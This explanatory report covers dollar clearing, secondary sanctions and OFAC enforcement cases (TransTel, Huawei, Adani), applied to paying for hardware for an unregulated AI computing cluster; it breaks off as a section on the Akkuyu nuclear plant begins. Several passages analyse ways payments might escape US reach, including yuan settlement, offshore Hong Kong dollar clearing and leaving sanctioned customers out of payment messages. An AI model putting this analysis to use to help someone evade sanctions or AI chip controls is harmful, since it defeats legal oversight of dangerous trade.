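# Dollar clearing, secondary sanctions and payment for AI hardware abroad

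## How a dollar payment crosses borders, and what sanctions attach to it

Dollar clearing is the settlement of dollar payments between banks. Most of it happens on the books of banks in the United States, even when the buyer, the seller and the goods have no other connection to the country. This lets the US government punish people who route forbidden business through American banks. It also lets the government threaten foreign banks and suppliers with the loss of those banks' services over deals that have no connection to the United States. This second practice is called secondary sanctions. Over the past decade, it has grown from a specialist matter into one of the US government's main tools against Iran, Russia and the firms that trade with them.

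Both powers matter for artificial intelligence because building a large computing site mostly means buying chips, servers, transformers, turbines and construction work from suppliers in several countries. A government that cannot inspect the site may still be able to stop its builders from paying those suppliers. Whether the builders could avoid this by paying in yuan or by barter depends on which part of a payment each rule applies to.

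### One payment of $100 million

Suppose a company in Jakarta has bought servers from a maker in Taipei and owes it $100 million. The buyer's bank in Jakarta does not belong to the American payment systems, so it follows the standard practice of keeping a dollar account at a bank in New York, its correspondent bank, which makes dollar payments on its behalf. The maker's bank in Taipei has a similar account at a different New York bank.

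When the buyer orders the payment, its bank in Jakarta checks the names against sanctions lists, takes $100 million off the buyer's dollar deposit, and sends its New York correspondent an instruction over SWIFT, the Belgium-based network that carries payment instructions between banks. The instruction is to debit the Jakarta bank's account and pay the Taipei bank's New York correspondent, for the benefit of the server maker. The first correspondent screens the names again, debits the account, and pays the second through one of two American settlement systems, Fedwire or CHIPS. The second correspondent credits the Taipei bank's account and notifies the bank, which then credits the server maker.

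If the two New York banks settle over Fedwire, the books change like this:

| Institution | Change in what it holds | Change in what it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Jakarta bank | $100m less in its New York account | $100m less to the buyer |
| First New York bank | $100m less at the Federal Reserve | $100m less to the Jakarta bank |
| Federal Reserve | none | $100m less to the first New York bank, $100m more to the second |
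| Second New York bank | $100m more at the Federal Reserve | $100m more to the Taipei bank |
| Taipei bank | $100m more in its New York account | $100m more to the server maker |

The Jakarta bank has given up a claim on one New York bank and the Taipei bank has gained a claim on another, so no dollars have left the United States.

Real chains are often longer. A small bank may have no New York account of its own and pay through a larger bank that does, and every bank in the chain then has to verify the transaction. Wong and Nelson (2021), in *International Financial Messaging Systems*, a report for the US Congress, cite users who waited one to five days for their money. The chain can also be shorter. If both foreign banks use the same New York correspondent, it moves the sum from one account to the other. If buyer and seller both keep dollar deposits at one bank in, say, Singapore, that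 bank can make the transfer on its own books, and the payment never reaches New York. The Singapore bank still needs dollars to back those deposits, and for these it normally relies on an American correspondent or its own New York branch.

### The message and the money

Swift (formerly written SWIFT) carries payment messages but does not move money, though news reports often imply that it does. The company has described its role as that of "a secure postman between its users", and Wong and Nelson are explicit that it neither clears nor settles payments. Swift counted an average of 53.3 million messages a day in 2024, and its *A year of shared progress* (2025) reports a record of more than 68 million in one day. Its chief executive for Europe, the Middle East and Africa has written that the equivalent of world GDP crosses the network every three days, a line her interviewer quoted at a conference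 run by the think tank Eurofi (2025). With world output at roughly $110 trillion a year, that comes to more than $35 trillion a day. The figure covers instructions in every currency, and a single payment can need several messages, so it does not measure how much money changes hands.

Fedwire, which belongs to the Federal Reserve Banks, settles payments between institutions that hold accounts with them. It settles each transfer individually by debiting one bank's account at the central bank and crediting another's, and the transfer is final at once. Federal Reserve Financial Services, the Reserve Banks' payments arm, put the average at more than $4.7 trillion a day in July 2025. A single transfer can be as large as one cent under $10 billion, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025). A $100 million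 payment is well under that limit, though it is some 18 times the 2024 average transfer of $5.4 million, and the median transfer was only about $18,000. Basic fees start at 97 cents a transfer, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Funds Service 2026 Fee Schedules*. Access to dollars is valuable to a foreign bank because of the business that depends on it, which is worth far more than the fee for any one payment.

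CHIPS is the private alternative, run by The Clearing House, with 42 participants. It reduces the cash banks need by offsetting their payments against each other. If the first New York bank owes the second $100 million for the servers, and the second owes the first $90 million on unrelated business, CHIPS can settle both with $10 million. The Clearing House estimates in *CHIPS® Delivers Record Value and Resilience for Participants in 2025* (2026) that this lets banks settle about $2 trillion a day with some $96 billion of funding, while a system without offsetting would need $442 billion. The daily average was $2.01 trillion in 2025 and $2.21 trillion over the first 83 business days of 2026, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026).

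Because payment messages are separate from the money, cutting a bank off from SWIFT takes away its usual means of sending instructions but does not close its accounts. If it has a willing correspondent, it can still send instructions through slower channels, as banks did by telex before SWIFT existed. A bank that keeps its SWIFT connection but loses its correspondents is worse off for dollar payments, because it can send instructions but has no account to debit. For the same reason, a new messaging network does not by itself give anyone a way to settle payments.

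Swift also answers first to European law. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, and Russian ones in 2022 and 2025, because EU regulations required it to, and it reconnected many of the Iranian banks after the EU delisted them in January 2016. In November 2018 it suspended certain Iranian banks again, but cited the stability of the global financial system rather than an EU regulation. Wong and Nelson note that US sanctions do not prohibit a Belgian company from carrying such banks' messages, but Congress had authorised penalties against messaging providers that kept serving certain Iranian banks, so Swift itself faced a threat of secondary sanctions.

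Banks can split a payment instruction into two messages, one sent straight from Jakarta to Taipei and the other, the "cover", sent to the New York banks that move the funds. Swift changed its format in 2010 so that the cover could include the customers behind the payment. Before that, the New York banks might see only the names of two foreign banks and an amount. A correspondent can screen only the names it receives, so a company that leaves a sanctioned customer out of the paperwork can still get its payment through.

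### Three ways to attach a sanction to the payment

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sanctions Primer*, US law has no single definition of "sanctions". The service's *U.S. Sanctions on Iran* distinguishes them by target, with primary sanctions restricting the people directly involved in the objectionable conduct and secondary sanctions deterring third parties from dealing with them. For payments, it is more useful to ask whether a rule requires a US nexus, meaning a link to the United States through a person, place, goods or payment.

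Primary sanctions are bans that apply to US persons and to conduct with a US nexus, and the government enforces them with fines or prosecution. Suppose the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, has put the Taipei server maker on the SDN List, its list of persons whose assets are blocked. The first New York bank is a US person, so it must freeze the $100 million when it sees the name. The money then stays in a blocked account, where neither the buyer nor the seller can use it, until OFAC licenses its release.

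Suppose that nobody in the chain is on a list, but the servers are bound for a customer in Iran. The buyer, the seller and their banks are all foreign. The payment message mentions only an invoice number, so both New York banks let it through. OFAC holds that in such cases the foreign company itself broke US law by causing American banks to provide a service they could not lawfully provide. Under this theory, called currency-based jurisdiction, a deal between foreigners falls under US sanctions law because its dollars cleared through a US bank. OFAC has fined CSE Global, a Singapore equipment supplier, on this basis, but lawyers still dispute the theory.

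Secondary sanctions can apply to deals that involve no US persons, US territory or dollar payments, according to a legal overview published by Mondaq. If the Taipei company supplies Iran in a deal that has no US connection, the Treasury has no violation to fine. It can, however, put the company on the SDN List or forbid American banks to hold accounts for the company's bank. Either penalty withdraws access to the US financial system, over which Washington has undoubted authority, so it needs no authority over the original deal.

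If the parties switched to yuan, the Jakarta bank would pay from an account at a Chinese bank, perhaps through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, and no New York bank would take part.

| Rule | Payment in dollars through New York | Same payment in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Primary sanctions | The New York bank must stop or freeze a payment involving a blocked person | Apply only if there is another US link, such as an American seller |
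| Currency-based jurisdiction | OFAC can claim that the payment itself broke US law | Falls away, since no dollars cleared |
| Secondary sanctions | Apply if the customer or the business is a target | Apply in the same way |
| Export controls | Follow the servers | Follow the servers |

So paying in yuan removes the step at which an American bank can freeze the money, and it removes one legal theory, but the threat against the foreign bank remains. Yuan may also make the payment harder to notice. Wong and Nelson report that the US Treasury finds SWIFT data helpful in tracing financial flows, and a payment whose instructions bypass both SWIFT and New York leaves less of a trail there. That would lower the risk of punishment, though the penalty would stay the same.

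### The legal bases

The main sanctions statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can use it to freeze property and forbid transactions within US jurisdiction, usually by executive order. Congress has added laws aimed at particular targets, such as the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017.

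Adding a person to the SDN List blocks their property within US jurisdiction and prohibits US persons from dealing with them. OFAC applies the same restrictions to any company in which one or more listed persons together own at least 50 percent, even if the company itself is not listed. If a cluster is built through several holding companies, checking only the buyer's name would therefore do little to establish whether sanctions apply.

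Limits on correspondent accounts are a narrower measure against banks. The Treasury forbids American banks to keep accounts for a foreign bank, or allows them only on strict conditions, but does not freeze the foreign bank's property. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-money-laundering provision, also lets the Treasury issue a rule barring US banks from holding accounts for a foreign bank that it finds to be a "primary money laundering concern".

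The trigger for secondary sanctions varies by programme, but in many it is a foreign bank's handling of a "significant transaction" for a sanctioned party. To judge significance, OFAC considers the transaction's size, how often such transactions recur, the goods involved and their strategic importance, and what the bank knew. There is no monetary threshold, according to Mondaq's overview. A bank would struggle to argue that a $100 million payment for AI servers was insignificant, but it would have to guess whether a $300,000 payment for cooling pumps was significant.

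Export controls are a separate body of law from sanctions, although companies often encounter both together. They are licensing rules on goods and technology, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Crowell & Moring's (2024) summary of the *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024), issued by the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice, gives two grounds on which foreign companies face exposure: dealing with sanctioned persons or jurisdictions, and dealing in items subject to the export regulations. A blocked person generally cannot pay through New York even for goods that need no export licence. If a chip does need a licence, a buyer under no sanctions still cannot lawfully receive it without one, whether he pays in dollars, yuan or crude oil. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology,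 so they can cover a server assembled in Taiwan. Banks also have some duties under export controls, which are discussed with the chip cases.

### Why a bank turns the customer away

A foreign bank facing secondary sanctions has to make a commercial decision. Let *p* be the probability that keeping a given customer will get the bank cut off from the United States, *V* the value to the bank of its US access, and *R* the profit it expects from the customer. A bank that cares only about expected profit refuses the customer when

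*p* × *V* > *R*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *R* divided by *V*.

To use invented numbers, suppose a global bank's US access is worth $20 billion, counting all the future business that depends on dollars, and the Jakarta server buyer would bring it $1 million in profit. The bank breaks even if the probability of losing that access is $1 million divided by $20 billion, or one in 20,000. If its lawyers put the risk at one in a thousand, the expected loss is $20 million and the bank turns the buyer down. The lawyers can think punishment unlikely and the bank will still refuse if they can't rule it out, which the vagueness of "significant" makes difficult.

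Suppose a small regional bank with almost no dollar business has US access worth $5 million, and the customer offers the same $1 million. The break-even probability of losing access is then 20 per cent. At a risk of one in a thousand the expected loss is $5,000, and even at one in ten it is $500,000, half the profit, so the bank takes the customer. If the account would earn it $8 million, it would take the customer even if it were certain to lose its US access.

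That last case marks the limit of the threat, at least in this simple model. Real banks differ from the model in several ways, most of which make refusal more likely. Managers don't treat the possible ruin of a bank as one more expected cost, and fines or the cost of an investigation add to the left-hand side. *V* also depends on the penalty. A ban on correspondent accounts costs the regional bank its small dollar business, whereas an SDN listing also drives away banks and trading partners in other currencies. If a listing would cost it $50 million in all, the break-even probability drops from 20 per cent to 2. But cutting off a very large bank would also hurt the United States and its allies, so *p* may be lowest for the banks with the most to lose.

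European companies' behavior fits the inequality fairly well. In 1996 the EU passed a "blocking statute" that prohibits European firms from complying with certain American sanctions. After Washington left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the EU still upheld the deal and the statute applied, but European firms left Iran anyway. Hilgenstock explains in *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* that they could not risk losing access to the US financial system. The statute in effect penalized leaving Iran, but the penalty was far smaller than *V*. European governments then set up INSTEX, a special channel for trade payments with Iran, and that failed too. A new channel can carry a payment, but it doesn't protect the company using it from punishment for the trade.

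Suppliers make the same calculation as banks. In December 2019 Congress imposed sanctions on companies providing pipe-laying vessels for Nord Stream 2, the gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, and the Swiss-based contractor Allseas left the project almost immediately. This is perhaps the more worrying precedent for anyone planning a power plant or a data centre, since a replacement bank is of little use if the contractor has gone. But the pipeline was eventually finished, so the threat delayed the work without preventing it. The Iran and Nord Stream 2 episodes both concern European companies with much to lose in the United States, the kind of case in which the inequality predicts success. They are much weaker evidence of how a small Chinese or Central Asian bank would respond. Hilgenstock, who wants Europe to adopt such measures itself, argues that they have also proved highly effective in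 countries outside the sanctions coalition, particularly against the "shadow fleet" of tankers that carries Russian oil and against breaches of export controls.

### When buying computers becomes an offence

A "cluster outside regulation" here means a hypothetical large AI computing site built where no government enforces AI rules or chip-export rules on it. The host country might have no such rules or might choose not to enforce them.

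Buying computers for a site like this is an offence only if some further condition applies. OFAC may have listed the buyer, or listed persons may own half or more of it. The site may be in a country under a sanctions programme, or serve a sector that one covers. Or the servers may contain chips that need a US export licence for that destination or user, in which case the offence is an export violation, whatever the currency. If none of these conditions applies, the $100 million from Jakarta to Taipei is an ordinary commercial payment, and the New York banks have no sanctions grounds for stopping it.

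That can change after the contract is signed. Between the first instalment and the last, the President could declare an emergency over unregulated AI computing, or OFAC could list the buyer under an existing programme. A bank considering such a customer would have to estimate *p* even while the business was lawful.

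## CSE Global: a Singapore equipment supplier fined for being paid in dollars

In July 2017 OFAC announced that CSE Global, a technology group based in Singapore, and its subsidiary CSE TransTel would pay $12,027,066 to settle alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran. The allegations concerned dollars that TransTel paid to vendors who supplied its Iranian projects, not the currency in which its customers paid it. On OFAC's view, a main contractor building a data centre could take yuan from its client to avoid the American banking system and still break US sanctions law by paying its subcontractors in dollars.

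TransTel supplied telecommunications systems to the oil and gas industry. Between August 2010 and November 2011, it accepted contracts and purchase orders from several Iranian companies to deliver and install equipment at the South Pars gas field, the South Pars power plant and the Reshadat oil field. At least two of these companies were on the SDN List by the time of the payments, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the Singapore firms. TransTel hired outside vendors, some of them Iranian, for part of the work.

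CSE Global and TransTel each kept a US dollar account and a Singapore dollar account at the same bank in Singapore, which OFAC did not name. On 20 April 2012, TransTel's managing director and CSE Global's chief executive signed a "letter of undertaking" to the bank. In return for continued service, TransTel promised not to route any transactions related to Iran through the bank, in Singapore or anywhere else. The first transfer that OFAC counted left TransTel's dollar account less than seven weeks later, on 4 June.

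By late March 2013 TransTel had sent 104 such transfers, totaling $11,111,812. All of them passed through the United States, and none included a reference to Iran, the projects or any Iranian party, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017). The transfers averaged about $107,000 and paid ordinary vendor invoices, which are common on any construction project.

The maximum penalty was $38,181,161, more than three times what TransTel had transferred. The statute caps the civil penalty for each violation at a fixed amount, then a little under $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Small payments therefore carry the highest potential penalty per dollar. A contractor who sends $10,000 to a cable supplier can face a penalty nearly thirty times the payment, while the cap for the $100 million server payment from Jakarta to Taipei would be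 $200 million.

OFAC treated the case as "egregious", mainly because senior managers knew what the company was doing and had misled the bank. It gave the company credit for a clean record over the previous five years, new compliance measures and cooperation with the investigation. The fine was about 31 per cent of the maximum and slightly more than the total value of the transfers.

### How a customer "causes" a bank to break the law

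OFAC based its case on the American banks' role in the payments, and did not claim that the Iran embargo generally prohibits a Singapore company from selling telephone systems to Iran. US regulations forbid the export of services from the United States to Iran, and OFAC counts payment processing as a service. By OFAC's reasoning, when a New York bank moved TransTel's money to a vendor on the South Pars project, the bank exported a financial service to Iran, even though it could not tell this from the payment message.

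The International Emergency Economic Powers Act makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions regulation or to "cause a violation" of one. The Iran regulations contain a similar prohibition. Because TransTel started the transfers and knew where the benefit of the payments would go, OFAC alleged that it had caused at least six financial institutions, several of them American, to violate the sanctions. In this settlement, OFAC penalized the customer and took no action against the banks, which had committed the violations unknowingly.

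Until November 2008, US regulations contained a "U-turn" exemption that let American banks process many Iran-related dollar payments from one non-Iranian foreign bank to another. If TransTel had made its transfers five years earlier, at least some might have been lawful. Washington still treats such exemptions as a policy choice, and the National Law Review's *September 2026 U.S. Sanctions Roundup* (2026) reports that OFAC has now removed the equivalent U-turn authorisation for Cuba, effective 30 September 2026.

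OFAC had previously brought similar cases against the foreign banks that handled the payments. In 2017, TransTel became the first foreign company outside finance that OFAC penalised where the dollar was the only link to the United States, according to *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction of U.S. Sanctions*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump. Karp, Gonzalez and colleagues (2017) also treated the case as a departure in *OFAC Breaks New Ground By Penalizing Non-U.S. Companies*, a note from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

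No court examined the theory in this case. The companies settled without a finding of fault and waived every legal objection to the agreement. SanctionLaw's *Did OFAC Have the Authority to Penalize TransTel?* describes the settlement as a sign that OFAC is reading its powers increasingly broadly. A settlement is weak evidence of how a judge would rule, because it reflects what a company would pay to end an investigation.

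### What happens to the bank, and to a customer who misleads it

TransTel's bank had good reason to ask for a written promise. The standard warning for foreign banks is the case of BNP Paribas, which pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving billions of dollars through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, often with the clients' names removed from the payment messages. It agreed to pay about $8.97 billion. New York's banking regulator also barred the bank for one year from clearing dollars through its New York branch for the business lines at the centre of the misconduct, including oil and gas finance.

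BNP Paribas kept its New York branch and most of its dollar business during the suspension, whereas secondary sanctions threaten a bank with the complete loss of its correspondent accounts. But even a partial suspension sends a bank's clients to a competitor for a service they use every day. Ernest Patrikis, a partner at the law firm White & Case, worried about this kind of penalty in Financier Worldwide's *Will enforcement of US sanctions reshape how US-dollar transactions are cleared?* (2014). He wrote that clearing dollars is a low-margin business that needs expensive systems and high volume. If regulators add suspensions to very large fines, some banks may leave the market, and the remaining payments will depend on fewer institutions.

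For a customer, Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is the more relevant comparison because the US government based criminal charges on statements made to a bank. Huawei did business in Iran through Skycom, a company registered in Hong Kong. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei controlled Skycom but told its banks that Skycom was a business partner. In 2013 Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, met a banker from HSBC, the British bank, and prosecutors later charged her with misleading him about Huawei's business in Iran.

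The fraud concerned HSBC's decision about whether it could keep clearing dollars for Huawei without breaking US sanctions. The bank relied on what Huawei told it about Skycom. Huawei's false statements let it keep a service that HSBC might otherwise have withdrawn, and exposed the bank to a legal risk it had not agreed to. According to Mint's *Why Huawei convicted in US?* (2026), the prosecution argued that the misstatements helped Huawei secure billions of dollars in US currency transactions and keep its access to dollar clearing.

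Canada arrested Meng in December 2018 at the US government's request. She returned to China in 2021 under an agreement with prosecutors, who later dropped the charges against her. The case against Huawei continued, and on 24 November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the company on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei expects to appeal, and the judge will sentence the company on 14 September 2027, according to The Standard's *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business* (2026).

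The size of Huawei's penalty has not been decided. In The Times of Israel's *Huawei heads to trial in US over Iran dealings, trade-secret theft allegations*, published before the verdict, Todd Haugh, a professor of business law at Indiana University, estimated a range of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Huawei's lawyer thinks the acquittal on racketeering could make a significant difference.

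Huawei is a less pure example than TransTel because its case had many connections to the United States besides dollar payments. Two of the convicted companies are its American subsidiaries, and much of the trial concerned the theft of technology from American firms. Huawei's lawyers sought dismissal partly on the ground that the case stretched American authority abroad, as reported in Associated Press' *China's Huawei Technologies Faces Racketeering Trial in New York* (2026), but it still went to trial.

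TransTel's broken promise led to a larger civil settlement, and Huawei's statements led to a criminal conviction. A company buying equipment for an unregulated cluster would face similar questions from its bank, perhaps on a form asking who will use the servers and where. If the company lies and the bank clears dollars relying on that answer, prosecutors may have a fraud case as well as a sanctions case. The threat of prosecution has limits, though. The Standard cites experts who say the prosecution did not undermine Huawei's business, and the company has meanwhile become central to China's plans for AI chips.

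### How much enforcement depends on the dollar

Abely and Anderson (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, an essay in the University of Chicago's online law review, tried to measure how often OFAC relies on dollar payments alone. They collected all 127 enforcement actions that OFAC made public during the first Trump administration and the Biden administration (20 January 2017 to 20 January 2025). Penalties and settlements totaled about $3.16 billion.

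For each action, they read OFAC's releases and settlement agreements and noted every link to the United States. They coded an action "Currency Only" if the only link they could find was correspondent banking, and "Currency Plus" if OFAC relied on correspondent banking and another link. They also coded one unclear case as "Currency Plus".

| Link to the United States | Actions | Penalties and settlements |
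|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing only | 18 (14%) | about $1.2bn (39%) |
| Dollar clearing and another link | 8 (6%) | about $675m (21%) |
| Other links only | 101 (80%) | about $1.2bn (40%) |

Twenty-six actions, a fifth of the total, accounted for about 60 per cent of the money. Their share of all actions was similar under both presidents, at 12 of 64 under Trump and 14 of 63 under Biden.

The dollar-based share of the penalty money looks less stable because of OFAC's $969 million settlement with Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. That case involved customers in the United States, so OFAC did not need the dollar link. With Binance included, dollar-based cases make up roughly a third of the penalty money under Biden, compared with 89 per cent under Trump. Without it, the Biden share rises to a little over 80 per cent, and the share for the whole eight-year period rises from 60 per cent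 to about 87.

Those percentages depend on a few very large settlements, though. Abely and Anderson note that Binance's settlement was one and a half times the size of the next largest, Standard Chartered's, which puts the latter at about $650 million, nearly all of the "Currency Plus" total. In the "Currency Only" group, the Italian bank UniCredit and its affiliates paid OFAC about $611 million in 2019 and British American Tobacco paid about $508 million in 2023, together about nine-tenths of the group's total. A single settlement with a US exchange or a European bank can thus change the annual shares substantially. The number of actions is a better guide than the dollar totals to how often OFAC uses the theory, though the totals better indicate how much a foreign company could lose.

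Another reason for caution is that the essay's coding depends on documents that OFAC wrote after negotiating with the companies, and OFAC may have known of American links that it saw no need to publish. The dollar-based cases account for almost 90 per cent of the reported transaction value, but the essay notes that the true share is lower because no value could be found for 20 of the 127 actions, all of them in the other group.

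Actions against companies that aren't banks continued after TransTel. They make up half of the 18 "Currency Only" actions, and their targets include a shipper, a plastics maker, an Italian animation company and a Vietnamese drinks company. In the case of Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai, the offence really did consist of being paid in dollars. The company sold tobacco to North Korea and received the payment through intermediaries outside the United States. It agreed to pay $332,500, although the tobacco never went near American territory.

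### A pause of sixteen months

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, OFAC seemed to stop using the theory. Abely and Anderson counted fifteen enforcement actions up to 15 May 2026, and every one involved a US person, conduct on US territory or both. They found this surprising in an administration with little patience for international law, and wrote that it was too early to tell whether the restraint would last.

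On 18 May 2026 OFAC announced a $275 million settlement with Adani Enterprises, the flagship company of the Indian conglomerate Adani Group. According to OFAC (2026), Adani bought 35 cargoes of liquefied petroleum gas from a trader in Dubai between November 2023 and June 2025 and brought them to India. The paperwork listed the gas as coming from Oman or Iraq, but it came from Iran. The only American link that OFAC described was that US financial institutions had processed dollar payments for 32 of the cargoes, totalling $192,104,044.

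Adani either never completed payment for the other three cargoes or paid entirely in dirhams, the currency of the United Arab Emirates, and OFAC did not count those cargoes as violations. Adani bought Iranian gas from the same supplier or its affiliates each time, but the purchases violated US law only where American banks had handled the money. However, paying in dirhams would not have protected Adani from secondary sanctions.

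The Adani case also involved a lesser degree of fault than TransTel's. TransTel's managers knew they were paying for Iranian projects and had promised not to. Adani had checked its counterparties against the SDN List, and none was sanctioned when the gas was shipped. OFAC said Adani should have noticed the warning signs. The price was implausibly low, the tankers hid their positions, and the first cargo was supposedly fully refrigerated gas from a port in Oman that had no facilities for exporting it. A bank in Dubai once held up a payment to the supplier because it suspected the gas was Iranian or Iraqi. OFAC concluded that Adani had acted recklessly and "had reason to know", and settled for 72 per cent of the maximum penalty, a much higher fraction than TransTel paid.

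The Adani case is probably the more important precedent for suppliers of AI hardware. A company can avoid TransTel's mistake by not lying to its bank, but avoiding Adani's means checking certificates that appear valid and investigating a trader that is not on any sanctions list. A server distributor that sold to a broker at an unusually high price, for delivery somewhere without a data centre, might face similar questions if the final customer turned out to be under sanctions.

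The case does not prove that OFAC has returned to using the theory routinely. Business Standard's *Adani settles alleged Iran sanctions violation case with US Treasury* reports that the settlement was part of a wider resolution of Adani's US legal troubles, including an $18 million agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission over alleged lies to investors and the expected dismissal of criminal fraud charges. A company negotiating all of this at once has little reason to fight one agency over jurisdiction. As with TransTel, the settlement includes no finding of guilt.

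OFAC's settlements in the autumn of 2026 relied on more conventional links to the United States. In September a US permanent resident agreed to pay $1.4 million over dealings with an Iranian software company, according to Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026). In October a freight forwarder, Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, settled for $175,015 over the import of a machine from a sanctioned supplier, and Bank of America settled for $11.7 million over failures in its own screening, according to The Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026). Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) adds a $1.53 million settlement with Extreme Networks over exports from the United States to a Russian missile maker. Adani paid more than 18 times as much as these four combined, so dollar-only cases seem to have remained rare and expensive after the pause.

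### Is clearing a payment enough of a connection?

No treaty sets general limits on how far a country may apply its laws abroad, so the limits come from customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Under the recognised grounds that Abely and Anderson list, a state may regulate conduct on its territory, conduct elsewhere that has effects there, and what its nationals do abroad. It may also regulate conduct that injures its nationals or threatens its fundamental security, and certain crimes that any state may punish. These grounds are not exhaustive, but the state should at least have a genuine connection to what it regulates or, on another view, the regulation should be reasonable.

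William Dodge, an American law professor, argues that none of the grounds covers a payment that merely passes through New York. The most promising is the effect on US territory, but he finds it difficult to see how clearing a transaction between foreigners that begins and ends abroad has a substantial effect there. Patrick Terry, another legal scholar, similarly argues that the clearing is too small a part of the deal to bring it within American territory. When an Indian buyer pays a Dubai seller for gas shipped from Iran to India, the American step takes place between two banks that neither party chose for their location.

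The US government answers that it is regulating a service American banks provide in New York, and that it may decide which services those banks provide and to whom. On this view, these are primary sanctions, and a foreigner who causes a bank to break them is responsible for the breach. Acting from abroad is not usually a defense for someone who causes a crime in another country.

Both sides accept that the bank acts in New York, but they disagree about whether the government may attribute that conduct to a foreign company and thereby regulate the foreign deal behind it. The government's position seems strongest where the foreign company deceives the American bank, as TransTel did by leaving Iran out of its payment messages. The bank would have refused the payments had it known, and the deception took effect in the United States. The government's position is weaker for a company like Adani,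 which was careless about where its gas came from and whose own bank chose the correspondent bank. In that case the payment's passage through the United States looks more incidental, and the claim comes closer to a rule that nobody may use dollars for a purpose the US government dislikes.

Dodge also argues from American law. Congress can authorise a breach of international law, but courts interpret statutes to avoid one where they fairly can. The emergency powers act lets the President regulate transactions by persons, or involving property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". If international law puts a foreign company's deal outside that jurisdiction, the President may lack the power to punish it unless Congress grants that power more clearly. The government can point to the ban on causing a violation, which Congress added to the act in 2007, but the ban does not explicitly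 cover foreigners whose only contact with the country is a wire transfer.

American courts have so far sided with the government more than the scholars do. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a manager at the Turkish state bank Halkbank, over a scheme to move Iranian money through American banks. The court accepted that he had conspired to have those banks export financial services to Iran, but rejected a separate theory that helping someone evade secondary sanctions was itself a crime under the act. Foreign bankers and contractors can be prosecuted over dollar payments through New York and, as Meng was, arrested in a third country, while a deal with no American link may lead to a listing and the loss of US access.

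Abely and Anderson take no final position on legality, but they note that if the critics are right, OFAC would have to give up the legal basis for most of the penalties it collected over eight years. Forcing that change would take a company willing to refuse a settlement, risk the maximum penalty and spend years in court against the government that controls its access to dollars. Foreign banks are rarely willing to do this, which is one reason the law remains unsettled.

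### Clearing dollars outside New York

If a dollar payment becomes an offence because it passes through the United States, a company might look for a way to pay in dollars that avoids that step. Patrikis wrote in Financier Worldwide in 2014 that banks could set up dollar payment systems in a European city or elsewhere. Clients' dollars would move as before, "only the payments would not run through New York City". He noted that the offshore dollar market grew partly in response to American regulation.

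Hong Kong, for example, has had its own dollar settlement system since 2000, with HSBC as the settlement institution. Participating banks keep dollar accounts with HSBC in Hong Kong. If the Jakarta bank and the Taipei bank both have such accounts, HSBC can settle the $100 million server payment on its own books.

Suppose again that the servers are going to Iran and that the Jakarta bank already has $100 million in its Hong Kong account. HSBC's Hong Kong bank is not a US person, no American bank processes the payment, and no service leaves the United States. The buyer therefore could not have caused an American bank to commit a violation, as OFAC's theory requires. The payment appears to create no legal link to the United States, even though it is in dollars. The name "currency-based jurisdiction" is slightly misleading, since the claim to jurisdiction depends on where the payment clears.

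Now suppose the Jakarta bank has only $40 million in Hong Kong and transfers the other $60 million from its account in New York. An American bank has then sent money abroad to fund the payment. The Iran regulations cover services that US persons supply to Iran "directly or indirectly", so the government could argue that the New York bank's transfer was part of the forbidden deal. The argument would be fairly strong if the Jakarta bank moved exactly $60 million for this one purchase. It would be much weaker if the bank topped up its Hong Kong account once a day to cover the net total of several hundred payments, because nobody could tell which dollars paid for the servers.

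A foreign branch of an American bank is a US person under the sanctions rules, so a payment still has a US link if the server maker keeps its account at the Hong Kong branch of a New York bank. The Iran rules also bind foreign subsidiaries that Americans own or control. A buyer would need to know the whole payment chain before concluding that it included no American banks, and small firms that pay through several intermediaries often don't know it.

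The seller also faces practical limits on what it can do with the money. The Taipei server maker may owe dollars to a chip designer in California, or want to put its profits in US Treasury bills. At some point it will probably need to move money to New York, and the American bank will then ask where the money came from. This second payment is further removed from the Iranian customer, but it creates a record, and a false answer would put the seller in something like Huawei's position.

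HSBC also has a lot to lose: in the terms used earlier, its *V* is enormous, while the profit from one payment is tiny. It runs a large American business, and in 2012 it paid US authorities about $1.9 billion over sanctions violations and failures in its money-laundering controls. It therefore has strong reason to screen a transfer on its Hong Kong books and refuse it if the parties look risky, whatever the law says about jurisdiction. A smaller bank could take more risk, but other banks would have to trust it with their dollar deposits.

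Offshore clearing can therefore take a payment outside OFAC's theory of causing, provided the dollars are already offshore and no US person handles them. A company that can meet those conditions can often use another currency just as easily. TransTel sent its 104 transfers from a bank where it also had a Singapore dollar account. If its vendors had accepted that currency, OFAC would have had no American clearing to base a fine on.

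## The Akkuyu nuclear plant: a construction payment frozen in New York

A payment of about $2 billion meant for Akkuyu, Turkey's first nuclear power plant, was frozen at JPMorgan Chase, the American bank that was supposed to pass it on. By contrast, TransTel's 104 transfers all went through, and the fine came years later.

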